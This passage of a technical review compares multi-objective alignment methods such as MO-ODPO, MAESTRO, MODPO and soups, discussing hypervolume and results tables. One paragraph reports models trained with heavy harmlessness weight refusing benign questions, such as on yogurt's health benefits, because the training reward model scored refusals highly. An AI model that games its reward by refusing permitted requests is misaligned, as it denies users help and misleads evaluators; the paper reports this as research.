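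PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but almost all of that lead came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have often preferred toxic answers. After training on it, the PPO model scored 79.4 for safety and the DPO model 67.3. On each of the other four datasets, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

The choice of data affected scores much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score of DPO models ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. One comparison is directly relevant to combining objectives. UltraFeedback rates each answer overall and on separate aspects, such as helpfulness and honesty. The average score was 61.0 when the preferred answer was chosen by its mean aspect rating, and 60.3 when it was chosen by its overall rating. This 0.7-point gain is as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

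Ivison and colleagues suspect, as Lambert does, that DPO performs worse than RL because it learns from a fixed set of answers. If so, a contrastive method in which the model generates new answers during training should perform as well as RL.

### MO-ODPO and reinforcement learning

Gupta and colleagues tested such a method, MO-ODPO, which applies DPO to pairs of the model's own answers and writes the desired weights into the prompt. They trained two small PaLM 2 models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's data, and for quality and factual consistency on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared it with four baselines:

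- A conditioned model trained with reinforcement learning, using the same kind of prompt.
- Rewarded Soups, with one reinforcement learning model per objective.
- ODPO Soups, the same method with models trained by online DPO.
- Rewards-in-Context.

The amount of compute was roughly equal. MO-ODPO trained one model for two epochs, while each soup trained two models for one epoch.

On both tasks and with both model sizes, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of all the baselines except ODPO Soups. ODPO Soups reached the highest score on each objective, but its single-objective models did poorly on the objective they were not trained for, so its trade-offs between those extremes were worse.

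Two of these comparisons isolate the effect of the loss fairly well. MO-ODPO has the same interface as the conditioned reinforcement learning model, and ODPO Soups uses the same merging method as Rewarded Soups. The contrastive version did better in both comparisons.

Gupta and colleagues also had a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses from each method. A response won only if it was better on one objective and at least tied on the other, and if swapping the order of the two responses didn't change the verdict. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 percentage points higher than the baselines', and its lead was smallest over the conditioned reinforcement learning model.

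The reinforcement learning baselines used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, so the results don't show that MO-ODPO would beat PPO. Training for the same number of epochs also doesn't guarantee equal sampling, because MO-ODPO needs two answers per prompt and REINFORCE can learn from one. All the methods used the same β, but DPO can move the model further at the same β because its labels don't record the size of the difference in reward. Part of MO-ODPO's lead could therefore come from a larger KL divergence, which the Pareto fronts don't show because they plot only rewards.

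### MAESTRO and MO-ODPO

Lee and colleagues got a very different result when they compared MO-ODPO with their own method, MAESTRO. Both methods train one model that takes the weights in its prompt, but MAESTRO uses PPO and adapts which weights it trains on. The experiments used Llama 2 7B with low-rank adapters and covered two pairs of objectives on BeaverTails: helpfulness with harmlessness, and helpfulness with humour.

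MAESTRO produced a well-spread front for both pairs. MO-ODPO's fronts collapsed, meaning that the model made nearly the same trade-off whatever weights it received. Training MO-ODPO for up to four epochs moved its fronts outwards a little but didn't spread them.

Lee and colleagues had no usable code for MO-ODPO, so they reimplemented it. They tried three learning rates, three distributions of weights and two values of β, so a lack of tuning does not obviously explain the collapse. They attribute it to their setup rather than to MO-ODPO itself, since Gupta and colleagues trained for longer, used a larger model and updated all its parameters.

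The weights affect DPO's labels only if changing them sometimes changes which answer wins. According to Lee and colleagues, this requires a starting model whose answers already differ on both objectives.

But another of their measurements suggests that the starting model met this condition. On BeaverTails, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked only 26% of response pairs the same way. If this also holds for two answers to the same prompt, switching from one extreme weighting to the other would change the label on about three quarters of pairs. Limited training or the small number of trainable parameters would then be a more likely cause.

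The main comparison left out MO-ODPO. It gives the hypervolume of each method's front, averaged over five runs, and the total GPU hours for harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | Harmlessness, helpfulness | Humour, helpfulness | Summary quality, faithfulness | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.1 |
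| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 9.0 |

MAESTRO led clearly on both BeaverTails tasks. On summaries, its lead over Bone Soups was much smaller than the variation between runs. Bone Soups might have done better with its extrapolation step, which Lee and colleagues left out because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set.

MORLHF needed 102 GPU hours for 11 weightings, or about 9.3 per model. One MAESTRO run therefore takes about as many GPU hours as one MORLHF run, and MAESTRO saves compute because it needs only one run. In the safety experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a MODPO run took 29% as long as a MORLHF run. If that ratio held here, training three MODPO models would take slightly fewer GPU hours than training one MAESTRO model, and training four would take more. This is only a rough estimate, since the two papers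 used different setups.

### Hypervolume

With two objectives, hypervolume is the area covered by the rectangles between the reference point and each model's result, counting any overlap once. It increases with higher scores and a wider range of trade-offs, but it also depends on the reference point.

Suppose one method produces a single balanced model with scores of (6, 6), and another produces two specialists with scores of (9, 2) and (2, 9):

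| Reference point | Balanced model | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25 | 15 |
| (0, 0) | 36 | 32 |
| (−2, −2) | 64 | 72 |

The balanced model has a larger hypervolume than the specialists with the first two reference points, but a smaller one with the third. Extreme results count for more when the reference point is more distant.

Scores from most reward models have no natural zero, so researchers have to choose the reference point. Lee and colleagues took the lowest score that any method reached on each objective and subtracted a tenth of the range. One very poor method can therefore move the reference point and change how the other methods rank. However, MAESTRO also led on both BeaverTails tasks by a measure that needs no reference point, the average weighted reward at the requested weights. On summaries, it came third by that measure, behind Panacea and Bone Soups.

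The number of weightings tested also affects the comparison, because an extra point can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. He and colleagues tested their conditioned model, MOC, at 11 weightings and MORLHF at five. MOC's hypervolume was 14.2 against MORLHF's 6.8 for humour and helpfulness, and 10.2 against 9.0 for harmlessness and helpfulness. The extra weightings could account for some of the gap for harmlessness and helpfulness. They are less likely to explain the gap for humour and helpfulness, since Rewarded Soups scored only 6.1 there with all 11 weightings.

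Hypervolume also does not measure whether a model follows instructions. A conditioned model that gave the most harmless answers when asked for the most helpful ones, and vice versa, would get the same score as one that did what users asked.

### Scores from the training rewards

The Pareto fronts in these papers mostly plot scores from the same reward models used in training, so a method can appear to improve by exploiting those models' errors.

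Lee and colleagues found an example in the harmlessness reward model for Anthropic's data. Models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, while another reward model not used in training penalised them. A small lead on harmlessness, like MORLHF's over MODPO, may therefore matter little if it comes from refusals. With the new reward models, MAESTRO still had the best front among the methods compared.

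Rankings also differ between papers. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* describes Rewards-in-Context as better than both Rewarded Soups and MORLHF. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Rewards-in-Context had a lower hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on both BeaverTails tasks.

Most of the comparisons cover two objectives, and the models with a published size have at most 14 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the results extend to the much larger models that companies release, or to the dozen or more rewards that some companies combine.

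### Strong and weak conflicts

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, compared several contrastive methods on UltraFeedback. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, with equal weights. Their own method, multi-head DPO, gives one shared network a separate output layer for each objective and mixes the outputs during generation. They also ran a test with conflicting data, on which the preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagreed. The table shows scores from reward models:

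| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness, conflicting data | Honesty, conflicting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| DPO on pooled pairs | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| DPO soups | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Multi-head DPO | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

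Pooling all the pairs into one dataset worked reasonably well on the full data, but on the conflicting data it left the model far worse than before training. Opposite labels should only have pulled the model back towards its original preferences, but training may have made both answers in a pair less likely and other, worse answers more likely. The methods that kept the objectives separate still improved both scores on the conflicting data.

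Leaving out conflicting pairs does not work well either. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* tested this when choosing which pairs to label for DPO, and the average reward fell in all nine settings.

The choice of method matters less when objectives hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues tried a different reward model for summary quality, and its rankings were almost unrelated to the faithfulness rankings. With this model, MAESTRO gave nearly the same answers at every weighting, and even separate MORLHF runs differed only slightly.

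Shen and colleagues also found that the best use of compute depends on whether a program can check the answers. On mathematics problems, contrastive training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 71.1% to at most 73.5%. In a separate experiment, they left the model unchanged but generated several candidates for each step and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, which raised accuracy from 68.5% to 79.9%. Training already substantially improved helpfulness, honesty and engagement.

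### Conditions and evidence

The table lists the approach that the available experiments favour under each condition.

| Condition | Favoured approach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed human comparisons or ratings, with little new sampling | Contrastive training | MODPO matched or beat MORLHF in less than a third of the GPU hours (Zhou and colleagues). DPO learned far more than GRPO from the same ratings (Ali and colleagues). |
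| Reward models that can score any answer, and a budget for sampling | Unclear | Online DPO beat REINFORCE on PaLM 2 (Gupta and colleagues), but its front collapsed on Llama 2, where PPO worked well (Lee and colleagues). |
| A discrete reward combined with a continuous one | Contrastive training | MODPO's lead in question answering was clearest in these cases (Zhou and colleagues). |
| Coding and reasoning | PPO | PPO led DPO by 2.9 and 1.3 points, but with a single reward (Ivison and colleagues). |
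| Up to about three weightings | Separate contrastive runs | This is a rough estimate from the GPU hours in two papers (Zhou and colleagues; Lee and colleagues). |
| Many weightings | One conditioned model | MAESTRO needed 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for 11 MORLHF runs (Lee and colleagues). |
| Strongly conflicting preference data | Contrastive methods that keep the objectives separate | DPO on pooled pairs did much worse than the untrained model, while MODPO improved on it (Shen and colleagues). |
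| Little conflict | The cheapest method | Even separate MORLHF runs gave similar results at every weighting (Lee and colleagues). |
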